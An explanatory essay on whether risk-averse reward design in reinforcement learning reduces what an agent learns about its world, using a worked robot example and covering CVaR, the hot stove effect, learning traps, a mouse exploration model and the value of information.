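# Whether risk-averse reward design in reinforcement learning degrades the agent's world knowledge

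## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Standard training aims for a high average reward. A high average can still include rare disasters, so engineers who build vehicles, robots or treatment planners often accept somewhat lower average performance to make the worst outcomes milder or less frequent. Risk-averse reinforcement learning is training with that aim.

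A common claim is that risk-averse training leaves an agent knowing less about how its environment works than training on the average outcome would. The argument is that an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes avoids options whose results it cannot foresee, so it tries fewer things and has less varied experience to learn from. The early steps of this argument are easy to find in print. For example, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) write in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that risk aversion generally makes exploration more conservative, because fewer policies meet a strict safety requirement, and that agents typically settle on inferior policies as a result. That conclusion is about how well the agent acts, and it would take a separate argument to show that the agent also knows less.

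### Agent, policy, return and world model

Suppose a robot delivers one parcel a day to the far side of a river. It can take a short bridge or a long road. Crossing the bridge normally earns a reward of 10, but on one crossing in ten the robot slips on ice and gets −40 instead. The road always earns 3.

The robot is the agent. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes (its state). Here, the state is being at the fork and the action is choosing a route. The return is the total reward of one episode, here one day. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) gives the usual formula, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. The robot's day is short enough to ignore discounting. A risk-neutral objective, which is to maximise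 the average return, favours the bridge, since the bridge averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 and the road yields 3. A risk-averse objective gives bad returns more weight than the average does, and may favour the road.

An agent's world model is whatever in it predicts what its actions will lead to. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use "model" more narrowly, to mean a pair of learned functions that predict the reward and the next state. Many agents have no such pair. A robot with a "model-free" algorithm might store only the number 5 for the bridge and 3 for the road. Those numbers are still predictions about the consequences of acting, though they contain little detail, so the claim about lost knowledge has to apply to them as well.

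### Three things that go by the name of risk aversion

One way to make the robot cautious is to change its rewards without changing the learning algorithm. The designer can add a penalty for slipping, or pass the rewards through a concave function, in which each extra unit of reward adds less than the one before, so a loss weighs more than an equal gain. If a slip loses the robot 80 instead of 40, the bridge's average falls to 1, and a robot that simply maximises its average reward takes the road.

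The designer can instead leave the rewards alone and change how the agent summarises the distribution of possible returns. Mahajan and Seymour write one family of these objectives as the average return minus λ times a measure of risk, where λ sets the strength of the aversion. With variance as the measure, the bridge scores 5 − 225λ, and any λ above about 0.009 makes the robot take the road. Mahajan and Seymour point out that variance penalises surprisingly good results as heavily as surprisingly bad ones. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, depends only on the worst returns.

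Pessimism is a different idea. A pessimistic agent lowers the estimated value of actions it has little data about. In one version, the robust decision process described by Mahajan and Seymour, the agent keeps a set of plausible models and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. Suppose the robot has crossed the bridge twice without slipping. That is compatible with a slip rate of zero but also with a rate of 30 per cent, at which the bridge would be worth −5 on average, so the pessimistic robot takes the road. After a thousand crossings, the plausible rates are close to 10 per cent. Even at the worst of them the bridge is worth about 4, so the robot crosses it.

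These designs respond to different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment that more data cannot remove, such as the ice, while epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data can reduce, such as not knowing the slip rate. In the gridworld of *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019), epistemic uncertainty comes solely from the agent not knowing which environment it is in, and it shrinks as the agent observes more transitions. A concave reward and a risk measure on the return both respond to aleatoric uncertainty, and pessimism responds to epistemic uncertainty. Strictly, a flat penalty on slipping responds to neither, because it only lowers the reward for one event. A robot that knows the slip rate precisely may therefore still refuse the bridge under CVaR, whereas the effect of pessimism fades with data. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse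 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalizes this for an agent averse to uncertainty about its own model. On average, the agent underestimates true values by an amount that grows with the degree of aversion and declines as data accumulate.

Papers use these labels inconsistently. In *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026), "pessimism" means lowering an action's value to account for the randomness of its one-step results, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Mahajan and Seymour describe a "pessimistic" form of Q-learning (a standard model-free algorithm) in which the agent gives weight to the worst action it might itself take later, which does not fit neatly into either kind of uncertainty. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) explicitly distinguishes CVaR, which it treats as a preference about the returns the environment produces, from uncertainty due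 to insufficient exploration. For any result about "risk-averse agents", it is therefore worth checking what the agent was averse to.

All three designs change what the agent is trying to achieve. Mahajan and Seymour, following an older taxonomy, distinguish such designs from methods that change how the agent explores, for instance by blocking dangerous actions. Blocking actions narrows the agent's experience directly. The claim about risk-averse objectives is more interesting because the goal alone is supposed to narrow experience.

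### CVaR, with one case worked through

CVaR at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of returns. Kastner and colleagues define it by means of the quantile function $F^{-1}(u)$, the return below or at which a fraction u of cases lie:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{\alpha} F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

The bridge can be treated as ten equally likely returns, nine of 10 and one of −40, with a mean of 5. At α = 0.2, its CVaR is the average of the worst two returns, −40 and 10, which is −15. At α = 0.1 only the −40 remains, and at α = 1 the CVaR equals the mean. For every α from 0.1 upwards, the bridge's CVaR is 10 − 5/α. The road's return never varies, so its CVaR is 3 at any level. An agent with α below roughly 0.71 therefore takes the road, and an agent with a larger α takes the bridge.

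The integral is the safe definition of CVaR. Many papers instead write CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile, which can give a different value when some returns are identical. In the bridge example the 0.2-quantile is 10 and every return is at or below 10, so this formula averages all the returns and gives 5, as if the agent were not risk-averse. Kastner and colleagues state that the two versions are equivalent only where the quantile function is strictly increasing, which rules out repeated returns like the nine 10s.

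CVaR can also be interpreted as caution about errors in the model, which blurs the line between caution about chance and caution about ignorance. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, showed that CVaR equals the expected result under worst-case model errors, given a limit on those errors. In the robot's case, imagine an opponent who may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, which is 5. The opponent raises the chance of a slip from 0.1 to 0.5, and the average becomes 0.5 × (−40) + 0.5 × 10 = −15, the same as the CVaR. The two kinds of caution still differ over time, because the opponent's limit stays fixed however much the robot learns, while a pessimist's set of plausible models shrinks.

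### Why a redesigned reward cannot in general reproduce CVaR

Raising the penalty for a slip to 80 made the ordinary robot behave like the CVaR robot. In general, though, CVaR is not equivalent to a harsher reward, and findings about penalties do not carry over to it.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They proved that if two such rewards rank all possible trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one total return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. An increasing concave function of the return keeps the order of trajectories but is not a rescaling, so no new Markovian reward can transform the return in this way, because the reward at each step takes no account of the running total. For example, a function that doubles the part of any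 single loss beyond 10 turns one loss of 40 into 70 but leaves four losses of 10 at a total of 40, although the two trajectories had the same return.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a variance penalty. Chance first hands the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If the penalty exceeds 2 per unit of variance, the agent does best by choosing the opposite of what chance delivered, so that the total is always 1. A memoryless policy, which responds only to the current state and has no record of the earlier draw, cannot do this. But for any Markovian reward, some memoryless policy maximises the average.

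CVaR is even further away, because it is not the average of any function of the return. Every objective that averages a score over outcomes satisfies what decision theorists call independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C. Suppose the robot's battery fails on half of all days, before it reaches the fork, for a return of −100. The worst fifth of days then consists entirely of battery failures, so CVaR at α = 0.2 is −100 whichever route the robot takes on the other days. CVaR strictly favoured the road before the failures were added and is now indifferent, which cannot happen with an objective that averages a score over outcomes. Bowling and colleagues prove that any preferences a Markovian reward can express must satisfy independence, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) concludes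 that no objective can be equivalent both to an expected utility and to something that is not one.

The same obstacle arises in dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by working backwards one step at a time. For fixed-length episodes without discounting, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that the only continuous objectives it can optimize exactly on the original states are the mean and the exponential utilities (averages of an exponential function of the return). For the exponential utilities, the method changes the recursion, not the reward.

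Skalse and Abate qualify this in two ways. First, if the aim is only to make one chosen policy optimal, some Markovian reward can always do so, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The 80-point slip was such a case, but the designer had to know beforehand that the road was the right answer. Second, in a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one history leading to it, a redesigned reward can produce any transformation of the return. The designer again needs detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would encourage different behaviour in other environments.

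The other qualification is that some rewards can express CVaR. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) gives a per-step reward that reproduces CVaR exactly, provided that the state also carries a running budget and the designer searches over a threshold. In the robot's one-step problem, this reward caps the day's earnings at the threshold. With a threshold of 3, the bridge scores 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 40 = −1.3 and the road scores 3. With a threshold of 10, the bridge scores higher, 5 to 3, but that solution converts back to a CVaR of only −15, so the search selects the threshold of 3 and the road. Over longer episodes, the budget records how much the agent has collected so far. A reward defined on the original states lacks this information and generally cannot express CVaR.

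### Four ways to measure what an agent knows

"World knowledge" needs to be defined as carefully as "risk-averse" because it can be measured in at least four ways, and an agent can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Coverage, the share of states and actions that appear in the agent's data, is the simplest measure to compute. A robot that has taken each route once has complete coverage of its small world, but there is a 90% chance that its single bridge crossing went smoothly and left it with no evidence that the bridge is dangerous.

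A more direct test is prediction error on a fixed test distribution, a set of situations chosen in advance and used for every agent. The set has to be fixed because a robot that only takes the road predicts its own trips perfectly, even if it is wrong about the bridge. Suppose half the test trips use the bridge, and the error is the squared difference between the predicted probability of a slip and the outcome (1 for a slip, 0 for none). A robot that predicts the true slip rate has an average error of 0.09 on the bridge trips, and no forecaster can do better because the ice is random. A robot that predicts no chance of a slip has an average error of 0.10. Over the whole test, the figures are 0.045 and 0.05. The difference is small, even though the mistake would send a CVaR-maximising robot over the bridge. Average prediction error will often differ this little when the event that matters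 is rare.

Accuracy of value estimates is a different standard from accuracy of predictions. Suppose a robot's model predicts that every crossing earns exactly 5, when 5 is the average return but no single crossing ever earns it. The model's estimate of the average is perfect, but its prediction is wrong on every trip. Kastner and colleagues construct a similar example with one state and two actions. With γ = 0.5, the returns from always taking the risky action are spread evenly between −2 and 2. An approximate model in which that return is always 0 gives the correct value for every policy, but it is useless for a risk-averse planner, which should avoid the risky action and would have no reason to under this model.

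The last measure is how much an observer could infer about the robot's beliefs from its policy alone. If a robot with α = 0.2 takes the road at a pay of 3, the observer can infer only that it puts the slip rate above 2.8 per cent. The observer can learn more by varying the road's pay to find where the robot changes route. A switch at −15, for example, corresponds to a believed slip rate of exactly 10 per cent. But at any slip rate of 20 per cent or higher, the worst fifth of crossings are all slips and the robot switches at −40, so the observer cannot distinguish a belief in 20 per cent from a belief in 60. A risk-neutral robot has a different switching point for every slip rate, but below 20 per cent that point moves only a fifth as much for the same change in slip rate, so small errors in belief are harder to detect. Two robots with identical beliefs can therefore reveal different amounts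 about them, and a lower score on this measure does not necessarily mean that the cautious robot has learned less.

### The three links of the claim

The claim has three parts: a risk-averse objective makes the agent explore less, less exploration yields narrower data, and narrower data yield worse knowledge. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

Changing the objective does not change behaviour when the same action is best under both objectives. If the road gave a reward of 6, the risk-neutral robot would take it too, and risk aversion would make no difference to what either robot experienced. Something close to this happened in the gridworld experiment in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. The paper describes risk-averse policies as generally more inclined to exploit existing knowledge, but the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents in the experiment behaved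 almost identically.

Cautious behaviour need not produce narrow data either. The long road may pass through twenty places while the bridge passes through two, in which case the cautious robot sees more places than the bold one. The data may also come from a source other than the agent's cautious behaviour. McCarthy and colleagues give their agent a separate policy used only to gather experience, and Mahajan and Seymour observe that animals learn about danger from the mistakes of others.

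What a robot learns from its data depends on its model. A robot that never crosses the bridge can still learn the bridge's slip rate if the road ices over in the same weather and the robot's model connects the two. It is also possible for a robot to cross a thousand times and learn nothing about slips, because its model keeps only the average.

Poor knowledge can also make an agent behave cautiously. McCarthy and colleagues tested a standard risk-averse algorithm in a maze much like the robot's problem, with a short path that occasionally brings a very large penalty and a longer one with a fixed, acceptable penalty. A risk-neutral agent took the short path. When the large penalty was rare enough, the risk-averse agent took neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to conservative exploration, which they say arose because the agent overestimated the penalty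 on the long path, the one a risk-averse agent should choose. An agent that avoids that path also gathers no data that could correct the estimate.

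## How avoiding an option preserves false beliefs about it

People and organisations can also keep avoiding an option they have misjudged, as the maze agent of McCarthy and colleagues did with a path. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on any stove lid, hot or cold.

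Learners correct overestimates more readily than underestimates. A learner who overrates an option goes back to it, and further results pull the estimate down, but one who underrates it stays away, so the estimate never changes. The errors that last are therefore mostly underestimates, even if first impressions err equally often in both directions.

### A worked example

Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so that its true average is 0. Many learners each try it once, and each tries again only if its own average so far is at least 0. Half of them draw −1 and stop. The other half draw +1 and try again, after which half of that group have an average of 1 and half have an average of 0. After at most two draws the mean belief is

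$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0) = -0.25$$

Every learner has correctly averaged what it saw. If all of them had drawn twice, the mean would have been 0, because half of those who began with −1 would have drawn +1 next, raising their average to 0. Instead, these learners, a quarter of the total, remain at −1, which accounts for the whole bias.

The average error grows as the process continues. A learner stops as soon as its running total falls below zero, which is certain to happen eventually in a fair sequence of gains and losses. In the long run, every learner abandons the option, and the mean belief is about −0.57.

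Now suppose the learners want some compensation for the risk and return only if their average is at least 0.5. Those with an average of 0 after two draws also stop, so the share who have stopped rises from one half to three quarters. The mean belief after two draws is still −0.25, because the additional quarter stopped with the correct estimate. Under the stricter standard, fewer learners get further data, but so far no one's belief is less accurate as a result.

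### Learners who sample less without stopping

In this example, a disappointed learner never returns to the option. But *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) showed that the bias remains even when disappointment only makes the learner sample the option less often. For instance, an animal that prefers one kind of plant still comes across the other kind sometimes while it searches.

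Denrell's learners draw twice from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those with a positive average then draw ten more times, and those with a negative average draw only once more. The final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of them are negative. The cause is unequal dilution. If the first two draws average 1, ten new draws dilute them and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, a single new draw dilutes them and the expected final average is −2/3. In general, for k first draws, h or l further draws depending on whether the first average exceeds a threshold c, and payoffs with standard deviation σ, the mean error is

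$$-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}}\left(\frac{1}{k+l}-\frac{1}{k+h}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{k\,c^{2}}{2\sigma^{2}}\right)$$

More variable payoffs increase the bias, and a larger first sample reduces it. With 20 initial draws instead of two, the mean error shrinks to about −0.025. Denrell also proved that, for any payoff distribution, the average belief is too low if a higher first average leads to a larger second sample, and too high if it leads to a smaller one. The same holds for learners who give recent payoffs more weight.

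The formula also applies to a more cautious learner, one that takes the ten extra draws only if its first average exceeds 0.5. The share of learners who take the large sample then falls from 50 to 24 per cent. The mean error shrinks to −0.110 because learners with mildly positive first impressions now keep those uncorrected too, and their positive errors partly cancel the negative ones. But individual beliefs become less accurate, with the average squared error rising from 0.208 to 0.228. Greater caution therefore leaves these learners knowing somewhat less, even though their average belief is closer to the truth.

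Learners can underestimate an option even when they account for how little data they have. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a distribution of beliefs held before any data, and revises its beliefs less when it has less evidence. Denrell proved that the average belief of such learners equals the average of the prior, whatever rule sets their sample sizes, but most of them can still end up below that average. In the expanded version of the paper, Denrell (2024) simulated Bayesian learners whose options had true values spread evenly around zero, with the same rule of two draws followed by ten or one. When the noise in the payoffs had the same variance as the true values, 53.4 per cent of the learners finished with a negative belief, and with five times that variance 57.7 per cent did, although only half of the options had negative true values. The average belief stayed at zero because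 the negative beliefs were generally based on fewer draws than the positive ones and so were less likely to be extreme.

A Bayesian learner with a low estimate at least records how uncertain that estimate is. A model-free agent that stores only one number per action does not, so it cannot distinguish an estimate based on one bad outcome from one based on a thousand outcomes.

Denrell notes that the bias disappears as samples accumulate, because the average of enough draws converges on the true value. This applies to learners who always keep sampling a little, but not to those in the first example, who stop for good.

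### Risk-neutral learners that look risk-averse

None of these learners has a risk-averse objective. Denrell and March offer the effect as an alternative explanation for behaviour that observers usually attribute to traits such as risk aversion or an unwillingness to change. They argue that any process that repeats its successes will be biased against risky and novel options. They also found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but makes the learner persist longer with options that really are bad.

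Suppose a risk-neutral delivery robot knows that the road's reward is 3, crosses the bridge on its first day, and each day after that takes whichever route has the better average so far. The bridge's true average is 5, so the robot ought to keep crossing. But a slip on any of the first seven crossings pulls the bridge's average below 3, and the robot then takes the road for good. The chance of at least one slip in seven crossings is 52 per cent, so more than half of these robots give up the better route within a week. From then on, they behave exactly as a CVaR-maximising robot does.

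The observer could tell the two apart by carrying both robots over the bridge a thousand times. The risk-neutral robot would learn that the bridge averages about 5 and start crossing. A CVaR robot with α = 0.2 would learn the same thing but stay on the road.

The effect can also lead a learner to favour a risky option. In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell proved that a risk-neutral learner may come to prefer a certain reward to a symmetric gamble with the same average, even if it follows the best possible learning policy. When the gamble has rare large losses, as the bridge does, the learner may instead come to prefer the gamble. If the road's reward were 5, the same as the bridge's average, 59 per cent of robots would have a perfect record after five crossings and would favour the bridge. Because these robots overestimate the bridge, they keep crossing it, and their error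 lasts only until they slip. Denrell also found that learners take more risks when they can see what reward a declined option would have given. This fits the mechanism, since avoiding an option then no longer prevents them from learning about it.

Standard learning algorithms show the same bias. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, analysed ε-greedy, which picks the action with the best average payoff so far, except in a small share ε of rounds, when it picks at random. They gave it one lever that always pays 0 and another that pays +1 or −1 with equal chance. If ε shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the random trials never run out, the probability that the algorithm picks the sure lever tends to 1. While the running total of the risky lever's payoffs is positive, the algorithm pulls that lever almost every round, so the total changes quickly.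 Once the total is negative, it changes only on the rare random trials, so it is negative nearly all the time.

Because the random trials never run out, the algorithm's average for the risky lever converges on the true value of 0. But an estimate just below 0 is enough to make it choose the sure lever. It therefore comes to avoid the risky lever completely while the error in its estimate shrinks to zero, so even total avoidance is weak evidence that an agent is ignorant about an option.

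Haupt and Narayanan removed the bias in two ways without changing the objective. One method gives more weight to payoffs from actions the algorithm was unlikely to choose, and works for two actions. The other adds a bonus to the estimate of any action with few trials, and works for any number of actions if the bonus is large enough. A stronger reweighting, which makes the value estimates themselves unbiased, made the algorithm favour risk in simulation. In another simulation, the risky lever paid between −1 and 1.2 and was better on average, but ε-greedy still favoured the sure lever for a long time before switching.

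### Learning traps without any randomness

In all these examples, bad luck creates the false belief and avoidance preserves it, but such a belief can also form without bad luck. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) uses the term "learning trap" for a lasting failure that results from learning step by step. It counts the hot stove effect as one and describes another in which every outcome is certain.

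In one experiment, 101 people played a beekeeper who decides, hive by hive, whether to collect honey. The bees differed in four features, such as striped or spotted bodies, and a particular combination of two features marked the dangerous varieties, which were a quarter of the total. Honey earned two cents and a sting cost ten. One group learned what was in a hive only if they opened it, while the other also learned what was in the hives they avoided.

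After 64 hives, Rich and Gureckis tested both groups without feedback. The people who had learned only from hives they opened chose correctly 71.5 per cent of the time, against 81.5 per cent for the others. They also guessed that 35.8 per cent of hives were dangerous, against 28.2 per cent for the others, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many of them seem to have settled on a one-feature rule, such as "avoid striped bees", when only striped bees with double wings were dangerous. For someone who ignores the wings, half of the striped bees sting, and opening a striped hive loses four cents on average. That person is right to avoid striped hives, even with no dislike of risk, but then never meets the harmless striped bees that would show the rule is wrong.

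Computer simulations in the same paper separate the effect of how much data a learner gets from the effect of which hives the data covers. A simulated learner that received feedback only on the hives it opened fell into the trap. Another that received feedback equally often, but on randomly chosen hives, learned the correct rule. The first learner had enough data overall, but not about the hives it avoided. The lasting bias also disappeared when the simulated learner could not shift its attention between features, so the trap depended on how the learner generalised as well as on what it saw.

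However, the two groups of people did not earn significantly different amounts, partly because a few in the better-informed group opened nearly everything. Those who had to open hives to learn also opened more of them at the start, which suggests they understood the value of finding out. Although Denrell considers the hot stove effect well supported by experiments, Rich and Gureckis report that its basic form, with a single uncertain option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

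### Timid mice and a new object

The most detailed attempt to combine a risk-averse objective with learning about danger is a model of how mice explore. Akiti and colleagues (2022) placed a harmless new object in an arena that the mice already knew and recorded how they investigated it. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, modelled this behaviour and fitted the model to each of the 26 animals.

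All the mice began with cautious visits, keeping the nose closer to the object than the tail. Twelve "brave" mice later switched to confident visits, in which they exposed the tail, and after an intense period they visited less often. Five "intermediate" mice also switched, but their visits did not become less frequent. Nine "timid" mice never made a confident visit during the experiment. They visited less often over time but did not stop.

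In the model, a mouse at the object fears that a predator will detect it, and the fear grows the longer it stays. A visit lasts two, three or four steps. If θ<sub>j</sub> is the extra chance of detection at step j, the chance of detection by step τ is

$$h_\tau = 1 - \prod_{j=2}^{\tau}(1-\theta_j)$$

The mouse starts with a prior for each θ<sub>j</sub>, which Shen and Dayan call its hazard prior, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Because no predator ever comes, every visit lowers the estimated danger, but by less if the prior is firmer. Suppose two mice both start with an estimate of 0.28 for θ<sub>2</sub>, the average fitted value for timid animals, but one is as confident as if it had made 5 earlier visits, and the other as if it had made 100. After ten uneventful visits, the first mouse's estimate is about 0.09 and the second's is still about 0.25.

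The mouse also learns nothing about θ<sub>3</sub> and θ<sub>4</sub> from short visits. If it estimates both at 0.5 and never stays beyond two steps, it will still expect a 75 per cent chance of detection on a four-step visit, even once it is certain that two steps are safe.

Two other parts of the model determine how often the mouse visits the object. The first is a store of curiosity, which draws the mouse to the object, runs down during visits and refills over time. The second is the mouse's assessment of the danger, which uses nested CVaR, a version of CVaR that applies risk aversion again at every step. This is like letting the opponent in the bridge example, who can multiply the probability of bad outcomes by up to 1/α, intervene before each step.

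In the fitted models, brave mice had loosely held priors, expected little extra danger from longer visits and had values of α closer to neutral. In the example that Shen and Dayan plot, a brave mouse's estimate of the danger is close to zero after ten visits. Timid mice had firm priors, expected long visits to be very dangerous and had lower values of α, and in the corresponding example the estimate hardly changes over ten visits. The timid mouse's curiosity runs out before its belief has changed, and it then visits too rarely and too briefly to learn that the object is safe. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring.

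The study may not show that risk aversion harms knowledge, because Shen and Dayan could not separate the effects of a low α from those of a pessimistic prior. A mouse that believes the chance of detection is 0.14 and doubles it out of risk aversion (α = 0.5) acts like a risk-neutral mouse that believes it is 0.28, although the first mouse's belief is closer to the true chance, which is zero. In the fits, a lower α could always make up for a more optimistic prior. A risk-neutral model, with α fixed at 1 and only the priors varying, fitted the whole range of behaviour equally well. But when all the mice shared one prior, differences in α alone could not reproduce the behaviour. Explaining the data therefore requires differences in belief, but the data do not show whether the mice also differed in risk aversion.

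The data contained little that could have settled the matter. The model has nine adjustable parameters per mouse, and Shen and Dayan fitted them to four or five summary figures for each animal. Nobody measured what the mice believed, so the belief that hardly moves is a property of the fitted model. Nine other mice had met the object before and saw it again in a new setting. Eight of them behaved like brave mice, as expected if knowledge reduces fear. But the fitted α was also higher for these eight than for the brave mice that were new to the object, although α is supposed to be a stable trait. Shen and Dayan call this surprising and say they cannot check whether the difference is real. When a reviewer questioned whether mice carry out such computations, Shen and Dayan replied that an animal could follow a ready-made habit that produces the same behaviour.

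Shen and Dayan also predict that even the most timid mouse would eventually approach confidently, because every visit is evidence of safety, although this could take a long time with a very pessimistic prior or a very low α. The experiment was too short to test this. In the model, a mouse could even become confident while making only short visits, and still be wrong about long ones. Forced exposure to the object should speed up learning. To separate the two causes of timidity, Shen and Dayan suggest testing animals in a series of environments, since experience gradually corrects a pessimistic prior, but risk aversion still affects behaviour after learning is complete.

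## When a risk-averse agent will pay for information

The learners in the hot stove examples return to an option when its record is good enough, and anything they learn is a by-product. An agent that plans ahead can explore deliberately, trying an option partly because the result might change its later choices. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do, by its own objective, if it can learn something before it acts. A planning agent explores when this value exceeds what it gives up by exploring, so whether risk aversion reduces exploration depends on how it changes both.

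### Free information and expected utility

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility (the average score it gives to possible outcomes) never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and identifies forerunners in the work of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage and in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

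Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of action j if hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and let $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ be the possible observations. The part of action j's expected utility that comes from cases in which the agent would observe $E_k$ is

$$f(j,k)=\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

An agent that does not look has to pick one action for all these cases together. An agent that looks can pick the best action for each, and

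$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that looks can still take the same action whatever it sees. It is larger unless one action is best after every possible observation.

The proof holds for any utilities $u_{ij}$, as long as the robot weights them by their probabilities. The robot still does this when a designer applies a concave function to its return, which changes only the values of $u_{ij}$. This kind of risk aversion can therefore raise or lower the value of free information to the robot, but cannot make it negative.

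The theorem assumes that the agent is sure it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that an agent that doubts this can be right to turn down free, relevant evidence. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning do not update by Bayes' rule, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to them. The theorem also assumes that the world does not change while the agent is observing it. Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, give a case in which every extra period of observation lowers the observer's chance of success because the target keeps moving.

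### What a single trial costs

Most agents can explore only by acting, and the action may go badly. A bandit problem isolates this risk. The agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and sees only the reward from the arm it chose. Suppose it knows that one arm gives a reward of 1 every round. The other arm gives either 0 every round or 2.2 every round, with equal probability, and one pull shows which. The agent plays T rounds, and its return is its total reward.

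An agent that pulls the unknown arm once and then keeps to the better arm collects 2.2T if the unknown arm pays and T − 1 if it does not. The mean is 1.6T − 0.5, compared with T for never trying the unknown arm. A risk-neutral agent therefore tries it at any horizon. Even with only one round, when the agent cannot use what it learns, the mean is 1.1, compared with 1 for the known arm.

A CVaR agent with α = 0.5 counts only the worst half of cases. Those are exactly the cases in which the arm pays nothing, so the CVaR of trying is T − 1 and the agent never tries, however long the horizon. With 1,000 rounds to play, it passes up an even chance of an extra 1,200 in order to avoid an even chance of losing 1. With α = 0.8 the CVaR of trying is 1.45T − 0.625, which exceeds T from T = 2 onwards. For any α above 0.5, the agent tries the arm if

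$$T > \frac{5}{12(\alpha-0.5)}$$

which means at least 9 rounds at α = 0.55 and 42 at α = 0.51. At 0.5 and below, no horizon is long enough.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of objective: the CVaR of the total return for an agent that has only a prior over possible environments. They prove that the opponent from the bridge example can split its budget of 1/α between making bad environments more likely and making bad luck within each environment more likely. The bandit involves no luck within an environment, so the opponent can use the whole budget on the prior. At α = 0.5, this doubles the chance of a worthless arm from one half to one. The agent then plans as if it already knew the arm was worthless, so testing the arm has no value. At α = 0.8, the opponent can raise the chance only to 0.625, so the agent still plans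 as if it were uncertain, and a test can have value.

The belief of the agent with α = 0.5 starts at one half and is still one half after a million rounds, so the agent never concludes that the arm is worthless. The common claim holds in full here, because the objective alone stops the agent from exploring, and the agent never learns the one thing it could have learned.

A concave utility can produce the same refusal. Let the agent maximise the average of 1 − exp(−ax), where x is the total return and a larger a means more risk aversion. A little algebra shows that the trial is worthwhile when

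$$e^{a}+e^{-1.2aT}<2$$

The second term vanishes as T grows, so an agent with a long enough horizon tries the arm if a is below ln 2, about 0.69. If a is ln 2 or more, the agent never explores, because its utility is bounded above. Relative to the sure total of T, a gain of any size adds at most 1 unit of utility, while a loss of 1 subtracts $e^a - 1$ units, which is at least 1 at these values of a.

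Other concave utilities are unbounded above, and agents that maximise them do respond to a longer horizon. An agent whose utility is the square root of the total return tries the arm whenever T is at least 2. Some risk-averse objectives therefore make an agent refuse to explore however long the horizon, but risk aversion alone does not.

The exponential agent that refuses the trial would still accept the answer if it were free, as Good's theorem implies. Compared with pulling the known arm throughout, it would give up as much as (ln 2)/a in reward for the answer when the horizon is very long. This amount equals 1, the reward the trial could lose, when a = ln 2. A risk-neutral agent that could not try the arm itself would give up as much as 0.6T, which grows with the horizon. The CVaR agent with α = 0.5 would give up nothing, because its worst half of cases yields T whether or not it has the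 answer.

All these agents plan optimally for a fixed degree of risk aversion. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent is cautious only about uncertainty in its own model, and this caution fades as it gathers data. With this kind of caution, an algorithm can keep its total shortfall against the best arm growing more slowly than the number of rounds.

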